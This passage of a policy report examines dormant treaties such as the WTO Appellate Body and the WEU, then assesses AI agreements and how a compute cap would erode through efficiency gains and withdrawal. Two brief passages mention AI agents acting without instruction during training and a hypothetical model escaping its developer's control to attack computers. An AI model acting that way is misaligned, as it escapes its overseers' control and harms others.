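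But weaker countries appeal into the void too. Indonesia did so in 2022 after losing a case to the EU over raw materials, and the EU complained in EEAS's *EU STATEMENTS AT THE DISPUTE SETTLEMENT BODY MEETING, 24 February 2026* (2026) that it had repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration instead. Power matters more when the winning country wants to retaliate. In 2021 the EU authorised itself to retaliate without WTO permission when a losing government blocks a ruling in this way, and Brazil followed. The EU's market is large enough for its retaliation to hurt Indonesia, whereas a small country's tariffs would barely affect the United States. So Naidu seems right that the breakdown favours powerful countries.

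The other arguments for ending an agreement carry less weight here. Hardly any government can believe the court still works, because members discuss its vacancies at meeting after meeting. The old arrangement has not prevented members from setting up a substitute, which depends on the WTO's own rules. Ending the WTO agreements would remove the tariff limits and the panels along with the empty court.

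Reviving the Appellate Body would be legally simple, since members need only fill seven posts. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed starting to fill them, and the United States refused. It was the 102nd time the group had made the proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States said it could not accept a fully operating Appellate Body while reform talks continued. In April, after a ministerial conference in Yaoundé failed, it had expressed doubt that even a reformed dispute system was viable and hinted that it preferred to settle disputes bilaterally (Third World Network).

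Brazil has proposed a smaller step, a political commitment by all members not to file appeals that the Appellate Body cannot hear. In October members also discussed making panel reports final, which would make rulings binding but end appeals. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inactive for years. They think many of the reform proposals would weaken appeals, and hope the MPIA will eventually cover every member.

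### The alliance that came back

The Western European Union (WEU) is an example of a successful revival. Its seven members were Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries. Under a 1948 treaty, revised in 1954, they promised to defend one another and limited West German weapons. NATO did nearly all the military work from the beginning. The WEU was useful mainly as a place for Britain to meet the other six members, who made up the European Community, and it lost that purpose when Britain joined the Community in 1973.

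For the next decade the organisation did very little. It kept a small secretariat in London, and its assembly of national parliamentarians still met in Paris. In the early 1980s, France and several of its neighbours wanted to discuss defence among Europeans. They could not easily do so in the European Community, because Denmark, Greece and Ireland objected. The WEU already had a treaty in force, and none of those three belonged to it. In October 1984 the members' foreign and defence ministers met in Rome and agreed to meet regularly, which required no new treaty or ratification.

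The results were modest. The WEU coordinated European minesweepers in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988, and in the 1990s its members gave it a role in peacekeeping and humanitarian missions. The European Union took over most of this work around 2000, and the WEU closed in 2011.

The WEU case supports keeping a dormant treaty, since a cheap secretariat and an old text saved governments a difficult negotiation. But it doesn't show that governments can easily revive a treaty after a serious breach. Members had stopped using the WEU treaty because other organisations served them better, not because any of them had violated it or lost trust in the others.

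### What replaces organisations that end

Governments can keep cooperating after they close an organisation. Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, traced what happened after 26 major international organisations ended. They gave each two scores from 0 to 3, one for whether another institution took over its functions, structure and legal basis, and one for whether its property, staff and other assets were passed on. Other institutions fully replaced or absorbed nine and carried on parts of another twelve, while nothing of the remaining five survived.

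The WEU scored 2 for legal and institutional continuity and 1 for assets. The EU took over the WEU's satellite centre and research institute but not its staff, and modelled its own security bodies on the WEU's. A full merger would have been difficult because the WEU was a defence alliance and several EU members were neutral.

These results give less reason to fear that ending an agreement leaves a permanent gap. The five agreements that disappeared completely often depended on one dominant state that had weakened, as the Warsaw Pact and the Soviet bloc's economic council did. In the other cases, governments usually still wanted to cooperate and found another way to do so.

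The study covers only major organisations, where its authors most expected to find successors, so its findings may be a poor guide to treaties without staff or buildings. A successor can also work less well or take a long time to arrive, and New START still has no replacement.

*The Death of Major International Organizations*, by two of the same researchers, helps explain why only 10 per cent of major organisations have died, against 33 per cent of minor ones. Replacing a major organisation is expensive and uncertain, its assets may be useful for something else, and its officials and their allies defend it or find it new work. But an organisation can survive for any of these reasons without deserving to. The League of Nations also had assets and staff, but its members decided that replacing it was worth the expense.

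### Dormancy and decay

An agreement is dormant if its parties could plausibly return to it, and decaying if that becomes less likely each year. The two can look alike from outside. The obvious signs to check are whether trained people remain, whether the parties whose conduct matters want to return, and whether the rules still suit current circumstances.

| | People | Shared wish to return | Fit of the rules |
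|---|---|---|---|
| Western European Union, early 1980s | Small secretariat and an assembly | Yes | Mostly, though the limits on West German weapons were out of date |
| International Institute of Agriculture, early 1940s | Not operating, but library and archives survived | No | Its functions were still needed |
| CFE Treaty, 2026 | Some national inspectors keep in practice | No, since Russia has left | Poor, because the limits assume two blocs |
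| Appellate Body, 2026 | No members | 132 WTO members want it, but the United States does not | Disputed |

The International Institute of Agriculture, founded in Rome in 1905, collected farming statistics for governments around the world. It stopped operating when war began in 1939. The world still needed its work, but the Allies did not want to revive an institute that Fascist Italy had sponsored. In Washington in 1943, they began planning the organisation that became the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The members dissolved the institute in 1946 and gave its library and archives to the FAO, which moved to Rome in 1951 after Italy offered it a building on generous terms.

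Reviving an empty agreement seems to depend most on whether governments want to return to it. If they do, they can appoint judges and train inspectors within a few years, and they can drop rules that no longer fit, as the WEU's members did when they agreed in 1984 to lift the remaining limits on West Germany's conventional weapons. Having staff and workable rules already in place makes a return quicker and cheaper, but it doesn't make governments want to return. The Appellate Body is therefore in worse condition than its popularity suggests, because the one government that rejects it can keep it empty.

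### When each side is right

The choice depends on whether keeping the old treaty raises the chance of a working one by enough to outweigh the loss from complying alone. Suppose again that there are two missile states, and that the second loses 2 a year by keeping to the limit while the first ignores it. A working treaty would be worth 50 to the second state. If it keeps the old treaty, there is a 6 per cent chance each year that both will return to it. If it ends the treaty, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that they will negotiate and ratify a new one. Keeping the treaty therefore adds 5 percentage points, worth 2.5 a year, which is slightly more than the 2 it loses. If the chance of a return falls to 4 per cent, the benefit falls to 1.5 and the state should end the treaty.

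Keeping a treaty is therefore easiest to justify when it puts little burden on the compliant side, when the other side might return to it under a new government or after a crisis, and when a replacement would be hard to ratify. The case is also stronger when the breach is public, so that nobody relies on protection they don't have. If other parts of the agreement still work, as in the WTO, governments would lose those parts by ending it.

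The case for ending a treaty is stronger when the treaty prevents a state from preparing for a danger that the treaty no longer controls, or when legislators keep citing it as a reason not to act. The case is also stronger when willing governments have a replacement ready and the old treaty lets an unwilling one veto it. In the example, if ending the treaty raised the yearly chance of a new one to 8 per cent, keeping it would be a mistake even if doing so cost nothing.

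Governments often have options between keeping an empty agreement and having none. NATO's members reduced the burden of the CFE Treaty by suspending it, and can still resume it. The MPIA's participants went further and restored binding appeals among themselves without giving up the rest of the WTO. Suspension makes little sense if the treaty's remaining value lies in limits that both sides still observe. The MPIA's approach works only for obligations that a willing group can usefully carry out without the state that caused the problem. Binding appeals between Brazil and the EU are useful even if the United States stays out, but a limit on missiles is much less useful if it leaves out the state building them.

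## What have states actually agreed about advanced AI?

No treaty devoted to AI was in force in December 2026. The Council of Europe had written one, on AI and human rights, but too few states had ratified it. Governments' other agreements on advanced AI were political commitments, and companies had made most of the detailed promises about dangerous models. The tests of limits, information, inspections and disputes can still show how much effect these promises have.

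### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a think-tank study, gives the usual argument for such a treaty, which is that national rules alone cannot regulate AI effectively because AI markets and risks cross borders.

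The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (Council of Europe, 2024) applies most fully to public authorities and companies acting for them. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include documenting the risks and, where appropriate, testing systems before they are used. If a government uses AI to decide who receives a disability benefit, for example, someone whose claim is refused should be able to get enough information to contest the decision and should be able to complain to an authority.

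Most of these duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a state with suitable laws can comply by keeping them. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "seek to ensure" give governments more discretion. Even the article on banning dangerous uses of AI requires a party only to assess whether it needs a ban.

The exceptions matter more for advanced AI. The convention does not cover national defence, and a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. It also does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore spend months training a very capable model without the convention applying. The parties must still exchange useful information about serious risks,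 including risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate".

The convention partly covers private companies. Each party must "address" the risks that companies create, but it can choose between applying the convention's principles to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine to take other measures, while the EU says it will apply the principles through its own AI Act. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this treatment of public and private bodies to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that critics were already complaining of loopholes and a lack of enforcement when the first governments signed.

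### Is the convention in force?

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. On 23 October 2026, its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026, and no date of entry into force. The Council of Europe's own table showed the same ratification count in September, according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026).

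These records show that the convention did not take effect in November 2025, although some websites say it did. It cannot have taken effect since then either, because it starts to apply on the first day of the month after a three-month wait that begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so at least three of the four ratifications still needed must come from member states. Fifteen member states have signed. If Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino joined the EU in ratifying, the convention could enter into force without any of the countries that lead in AI. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel have signed but not ratified.

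China has not signed the convention and currently cannot, because only the Council's members, the EU and the other states that helped draft it may sign. Once the convention is in force, the Council can invite more states to join, but every existing party must agree, so any one of them could keep China out.

Portfolio describes the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's views on why ratification has been so slow. He calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments get credit for signing without having to change much at home. They may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which would meet after entry into force to discuss how states interpret and carry out the convention. It might gradually create expectations that narrow a government's choices while its competitors remain free, even though it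 would not be a court and could not punish anyone.

Ordinary domestic procedure explains some of the delay. Switzerland, for example, planned to draft the necessary legal changes for consultation by the end of 2026, according to Swissinfo. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) describes a conference in Zurich in September 2026 at which Switzerland was still discussing its path to ratification. But procedure cannot be the whole explanation, since the high seas agreement got the sixty ratifications it needed in about two years.

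The EU could move first because it had already passed the AI Act, so ratifying required little new law, which makes the convention look shallow for the EU. A state with no independent body to oversee AI would have to do more, because Article 26 requires each party to have one with enough powers, expertise and money to do the job.

Even if the convention were in force, it would do poorly on the other tests of substance. Each party would have to report on its performance within two years of joining and periodically after that. There would be no international inspectors. Parties would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means they chose, and no court would rule if they couldn't agree. A party could leave on a little over three months' notice.

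### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have discussed the most capable models more directly at a series of summits. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that such models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on understanding the risks, but set no limits and left each country to choose its own policies.

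The Bletchley summit led to some exchange of information. Governments backed an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. The report is a real result, but collecting published research is very different from a government declaring what its own laboratories are doing.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU went further and said they would develop proposals on *risk thresholds*, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without extra safeguards, in time for the following summit in France. China did not sign. The Paris summit of February 2025 produced no thresholds. About sixty countries, including China, signed a more general statement about inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it.

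In February 2026 more than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi that relied on voluntary cooperation. That July ministers and leaders from some 160 countries attended a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, but it was only a discussion, according to OhmyNews' *미국과 중국의 위험한 AI 질주... 빅테크들은 속도조절*. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

It seems to have become easier to get governments to join talks on AI as the subject has moved away from limits. The Seoul promise on thresholds also shows that a political commitment can lapse without any government having to give notice that it is dropping the work, suspend anything or explain itself to the others.

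### What the companies promised

Sixteen AI companies made their own commitments at Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to say which severe risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. This is the closest any of these documents comes to a limit on advanced AI, but each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether its own models have reached it.

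METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve of the twenty companies that made the commitments had published safety policies. Those twelve wrote the document they had promised, but outsiders can rarely check whether they follow it.

The average score of 53 per cent often cited in discussions of company promises comes from *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It concerns commitments made to the White House, not those made in Seoul. Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023, and nine more companies had followed by the summer of 2024. The commitments included testing models before release and protecting *model weights*, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model.

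The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and marked all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. The companies averaged 17 per cent on protecting model weights, and eleven of them scored zero.

The 53 per cent therefore measures public evidence, and people who quote it as a rate of compliance go further than the study did. A company could score badly even if it guarded its weights well, because it might say little about how in case the details helped a thief. The score could also be too high if a company published a good policy and then ignored it. For about half of what the companies promised, the study found no good public evidence that they had done it.

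A company can also change the promise itself. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had pledged to pause development without adequate safeguards. Under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

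A reasonable argument for this change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it, which could leave everyone less safe. But the old pledge mattered most when rivals were close, because a company far ahead risks little by pausing. The new condition is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed and which made no exception for companies with close competitors.

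Unlike a government that stops carrying out a treaty but stays in it, Anthropic openly changed the text, so anyone who reads the new policy can see that the old pledge is gone. But a company's promise has little protection, since Anthropic needed no one else's consent to remove the pledge.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, three years after the first White House commitments, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in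 court.

The promise of an external auditor is the most useful part, because an auditor with access to a company's records could check things that Wang and her colleagues could not see from public documents. How much this achieves will depend on who chooses the auditors, what they may look at and whether anyone publishes their findings.

The administration has since asked companies to do more, again without requiring it. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force called on them to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to repair any harm, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). A week later three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions during training and evaluation without being instructed to. The practices cover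 preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have agreed to talk about it. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

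The governments used different names for the dialogue. The Americans called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026) that China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though Beijing also said it valued Washington's use of its own term. The difference may be only branding, but it would matter if the Americans meant to discuss only the most powerful future systems and the Chinese meant to discuss AI in general, including access to technology.

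Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip.

Bessent described the agreement in ways that differ in meaning. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and then that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single vehicle by itself would break the first version of the rule. It would comply with the last version if a human had ordered the operation it was part of.

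Even the broadest version would be hard to verify. Suppose software selects a hundred targets and an officer approves the whole list in one minute. A human has taken part, but has hardly made a separate decision about each target. Another government could not tell from a satellite photograph how long the officer spent on the list, or whether any officer was involved.

The understanding follows a narrower one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise was easier to keep because neither government appeared to want to hand the decision to a machine. The new understanding extends to conventional warfare, where autonomous weapons could be very useful, so it could have more substance if the two governments settled what it covers.

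They did not agree to slow the development of AI. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Chip controls and the trade truce remained separate matters. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

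On 14 September Trump had already accused people who wanted to slow AI down of hypocrisy. The same day a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that scaremongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only hinder good global governance. Guo's words seem ambiguous. OhmyNews takes them as a rejection of a slowdown too, but someone who wanted both countries to slow down might also complain about vicious competition.

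The leaders have held their meetings, but most of the rest of the arrangement has only been announced. By early December neither government appeared to have reported using the incident channel. Earlier experience gives some reason for caution. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before Biden left office. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The incident channel would be of little use if either side likewise refused to answer when relations were bad.

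The channel also depends on what each government knows. If an American model escaped its developer's control and attacked computers in China, the US government could warn China only if the developer had told it. California has required large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state since January 2026, but the federal practices published in October are voluntary. The administration could therefore make its promise to China more credible by first requiring American developers to report such incidents.

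### Which of these could become empty?

The table applies the four tests to the main instruments as they stood in December 2026.

| | Limits | Information | Inspections | Disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention (treaty, not in force) | General duties, with wide exceptions | Reports would start after entry into force | National bodies only | Negotiation |
| Summit declarations (political) | None | A shared scientific report | None | No procedure |
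| Seoul commitments (companies) | Each company sets its own | Twelve of twenty published a policy | No independent inspectors | No procedure |
| US-China dialogue and channel (political) | None | Announced | None | Talks |
| US-China understanding on military AI (political) | Human involvement, with unclear scope | None known | None known | None known |
| White House accord (companies and US government) | Internal controls | Depends on what auditors publish | External auditor promised | No enforcement |

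Only the convention would bind states, so only it could become an empty agreement. It would first have to enter into force and have some substance to lose. It would probably require little change from states that already regulate AI and protect human rights well. The independent oversight body and the right to complain could make a real difference in other states, and those are the provisions to watch for signs of weakening.

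The convention is less likely than an arms control treaty to become outdated as the technology changes, because it doesn't rely on a list of weapons or a fixed number. Its definition of an AI system is broad, and its principles could apply to systems that nobody has built yet. The exception for national security is a greater weakness. If governments come to treat their most capable models as security assets, a growing share of important AI activity could fall outside the convention without anyone breaking it. The parties could not easily narrow the exception, since an amendment takes effect only after all of them accept it.

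The other instruments are company promises or political commitments with little substance. Non-binding agreements can still be useful, as SALT II was. But SALT II set limits that each side could count, and that either side could stop observing if the other did. The understanding on military AI sets no countable limits, and the summit declarations contain no commitment that one government could stop honoring if another did.

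The incident channel has the best chance of gaining substance, even though it sets no limits. Both countries would benefit from a quick warning about an out-of-control model, and neither would have to slow its research to give one. Each government could also judge fairly easily whether the channel worked, by checking whether an incident it already knew about from another source was reported by the other.

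Commitments with little substance can do some of the same harm as empty treaties. A legislator who hears that six companies have signed an accord with outside auditors may think a law is unnecessary. The risk is greater because these promises are recent, their names sound impressive, and it may take years to find out whether anyone has kept them.

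## Would a binding limit on AI development erode in the same ways?

No binding limit on the development of advanced AI exists. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Any forecast of how a limit would erode therefore relies on analogy with other treaties, and specialists disagree about whether the analogy is fair.

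Suppose the United States and China agree that no one under their control may train an AI system with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The largest training runs have probably already passed that figure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so this *compute cap* would restrain the leading companies from the first day. Under the agreement, each government must declare its large data centres and admit the other's inspectors, and may leave on three months' notice.

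### Chips, minerals and Taiwan

The United States and China already trade concessions across several disputes. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded a month later with broad controls on rare earths. Both shelved these measures under a trade truce that October, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. In September 2026 they extended the truce to 10 January 2027. The National's *China and US agree to tariff cuts on $30 billion in goods* (2026) reported that they agreed on tariff cuts and the AI dialogue at the same time, so talks on AI have been part of a trade package from the start.

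The truce depends partly on an unwritten bargain in which the United States holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department strained that bargain by announcing that overseas data centres would need American approval to provide substantial computing capacity to Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

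Chip controls would be the easiest dispute to link to a compute cap, because both concern the same machines. China could argue that once it has accepted a limit on training, the United States has no reason to deny it chips. It could then refuse to ratify the treaty, or to declare its data centres, until the controls ended. It would also have a practical reason not to declare them, because an honest declaration would show American officials where its smuggled chips were. The Institute for Progress expected such chips to supply another 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power. The arbitrators in the Indus case could separate terrorism from the use of rivers, but a tribunal would find it much harder to separate chips from a treaty about computing.

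In December 2024 China responded to American chip restrictions by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It later suspended the ban and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, which chipmakers use. If the United States tightened its chip controls after an AI treaty took effect, China could restore the ban. The United States might then turn away Chinese inspectors, even though China had kept to the cap.

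Taiwan could cause a more serious break. In September China threatened to cancel that month's summit with the United States if Washington approved new arms sales to Taiwan first, according to The Straits Times' *China threatens to cancel summit if US approves new arms sales* (2026). NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump* reports that Trump has stalled a $14 billion arms package and said in May that he could use it as a bargaining chip. Boston 25 News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* suggests that limited manufacturing capacity may also explain delays in arms deliveries. China has already refused nuclear talks because of arms sales to Taiwan, so it could plausibly suspend AI inspections for the same reason.

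Some evidence suggests that AI agreements could survive these disputes. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that competition over AI would not affect the leaders' understanding on military AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. But no written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also requires little of either side at present, so a government gains little leverage by withholding it.

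China's restraint after the November chip rules is better evidence. China said the rules violated the leaders' understandings, yet it extended the minerals suspension. Zhou Mi, a researcher at its commerce ministry, said China was "having some patience" but still had many options, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A government that values the wider relationship may let one grievance pass. But this patience seems to depend heavily on the two presidents. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA he expected more "tit-for-tat" once the new US Congress convened in January, and a compute cap would have to last through many Congresses.

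### Waiting for ratification

An AI treaty would need the approval of two thirds of the US Senate, or 67 votes if every senator took part. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, and some of them want strict limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But the House does not vote on treaties, and a treaty could hardly get 67 votes in the Senate without many Republicans. Trump has also rejected global regulation of AI.

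In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties. It is unlikely to reject one that the Communist Party's leaders support, so the decision is effectively made earlier, when ministries and the armed forces bargain with each other. Outsiders can barely follow this bargaining. The process can also be slow. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and still has not ratified it.

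AI would keep advancing while an agreement waited to enter into force. New START took ten months from signature to entry into force, which was fast for an arms treaty, and START II waited three years for the US Senate alone. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines results from 38 tests into a single scale of capability and finds that the best models improved each year by about as much as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both released in 2025.

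A delay would also make the cap harder to accept. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, or nearly fourfold in ten months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If negotiators set the cap at the size of the largest run on the day they signed, companies would have to cut their largest runs to about a quarter of their size by the time the treaty took effect. Each month that senators waited would give companies more reason to lobby against the treaty.

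The treaty also could not reliably undo what companies had trained during the wait for it to take effect. A state can retire a surplus bomber in that time, but a very large training run, like a nuclear test, is hard to reverse. The developer can delete the finished model, but inspectors could never be sure that no copy survived.

### How quickly could a state resume?

A state might be able to start a large training run within weeks of leaving a compute cap, whereas rebuilding missile factories after leaving a missile treaty may take years. The state's chips would still be working, because companies would have used them under the cap to run existing models for customers and to train smaller ones.

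Suppose a company has 500,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a day, so a run ten times the cap would take 58 days. Equipment failures could lengthen the run, and the chips would need fast connections between them. But the company could prepare its data and software during the three months' notice without breaking the treaty. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) describes a similar problem with inspections: once the inspectors leave, a state can update its software far faster than it can build a missile.

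The other government would have to be ready to respond just as quickly. It would encourage its companies to keep their largest groups of chips together and to plan bigger training runs, and it would resist any proposal to dismantle hardware. Unlike an idle missile factory, which costs money to maintain, a data centre earns money while the treaty is in force. Hedging against the treaty's collapse would therefore cost little and break no rule, so both sides would probably do it from the beginning.

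Small leads strengthen the temptation to leave a treaty. In late 2025 the ten most capable models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other on the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built. The best models were advancing by 0.55 units a year, so the ten were only four or five months apart. The gap between the United States and China may be wider than this. But if it were this small, a government that expected its rival to leave the treaty would have good reason to leave first.

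### Obeying a cap that no longer protects anyone

Linkage, failed ratification and withdrawal all require a government to stop cooperating. A compute cap could also fail while every party obeyed it, as the missile limit did when both armed forces moved their money into drones. This is probably a greater danger for AI than for most weapons, because researchers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with the same amount of computation.

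If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a system trained at the cap after one year performs like one that would have needed three times the cap at the start. The multiple rises to 9 after two years and 27 after three. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it reaches 216 after three years. Suppose negotiators had chosen the cap to prevent systems that would have needed 100 times as much computation at the start. The last column of the table shows when companies could build such systems without exceeding the cap.

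| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After three years | After five years | Time to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 | 8 | 32 | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 3 | 27 | 243 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 6 | 216 | 7,776 | 2.6 years |

The cap would still pass the strictest test of substance, because companies would do more without it. Their largest runs might otherwise keep growing fivefold a year and use 125 times as much computation after three years, on top of the gains in efficiency. But the cap would fail at its purpose, because companies could lawfully build the systems it was meant to prevent.

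States have left this kind of gap in rules before. Before the First World War, they banned poison gas, but only if it was released from projectiles. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, was technically allowed because the gas came from canisters.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

The figure of three times a year comes largely from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Over three years the range is 6 to 147, so the study is compatible both with a cap that weakens slowly and with one that is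 soon useless.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this estimate with two similar ones. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found about threefold. *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models, not of training them, so its agreement with the other figures is weaker evidence than it seems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year for training.

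*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate of how quickly the minimum computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. The estimate relies partly on subjective weights. At 60 times a year, the computation needed would fall by a factor of 216,000 over three years. But developers who are catching up can learn from larger models, for example by training on their answers. If a cap prevented anyone from building larger models, these gains would probably slow, though they could continue for a while if companies kept very large models trained before the treaty.

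There is also evidence that efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested individual innovations on small models. The innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, although an earlier estimate put the total improvement from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. Much of the rest seemed to come from methods that help more as training runs grow. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a more demanding level.

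If most gains need ever larger training runs, a cap would prevent many of them, and the figure of 27 could be too high. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so their results may not apply to the largest systems. Developers can also improve a finished model by letting it use more computation on each question, which a cap on training would not limit.

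### Could the parties keep the cap tight?

The parties could lower the cap as methods improved, much as members of the Montreal Protocol tightened their limits on CFCs. To offset a threefold yearly gain, they would have to cut the cap from 10²⁶ operations to about 4 × 10²⁴ after three years, or to about 5 × 10²³ if the yearly gain were sixfold.

Each cut would require inspectors to monitor more computers. With 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example, a run at the original cap would take 289 days. A run at the lower cap would take about eleven days if efficiency had tripled each year, and a little over one day if it had grown sixfold each year. Inspectors who had started with a few enormous data centres would have to watch many ordinary ones. The parties would also have to agree on how fast efficiency was improving, although estimates vary widely and companies keep their best methods secret.

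Another option is to restrict the research that produces the gains. Gundlach and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging here, because if the benefits of important methods show up only in large runs, the cap itself would make those methods harder to discover. But researchers can test many ideas on a few chips, and one government could not easily tell whether another was enforcing a ban. A ban would also affect universities and companies with no interest in dangerous systems. Lowering the cap seems more practical, at least for the first few years, while the runs that matter still need large data centres.

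### Would China sign and cheat?

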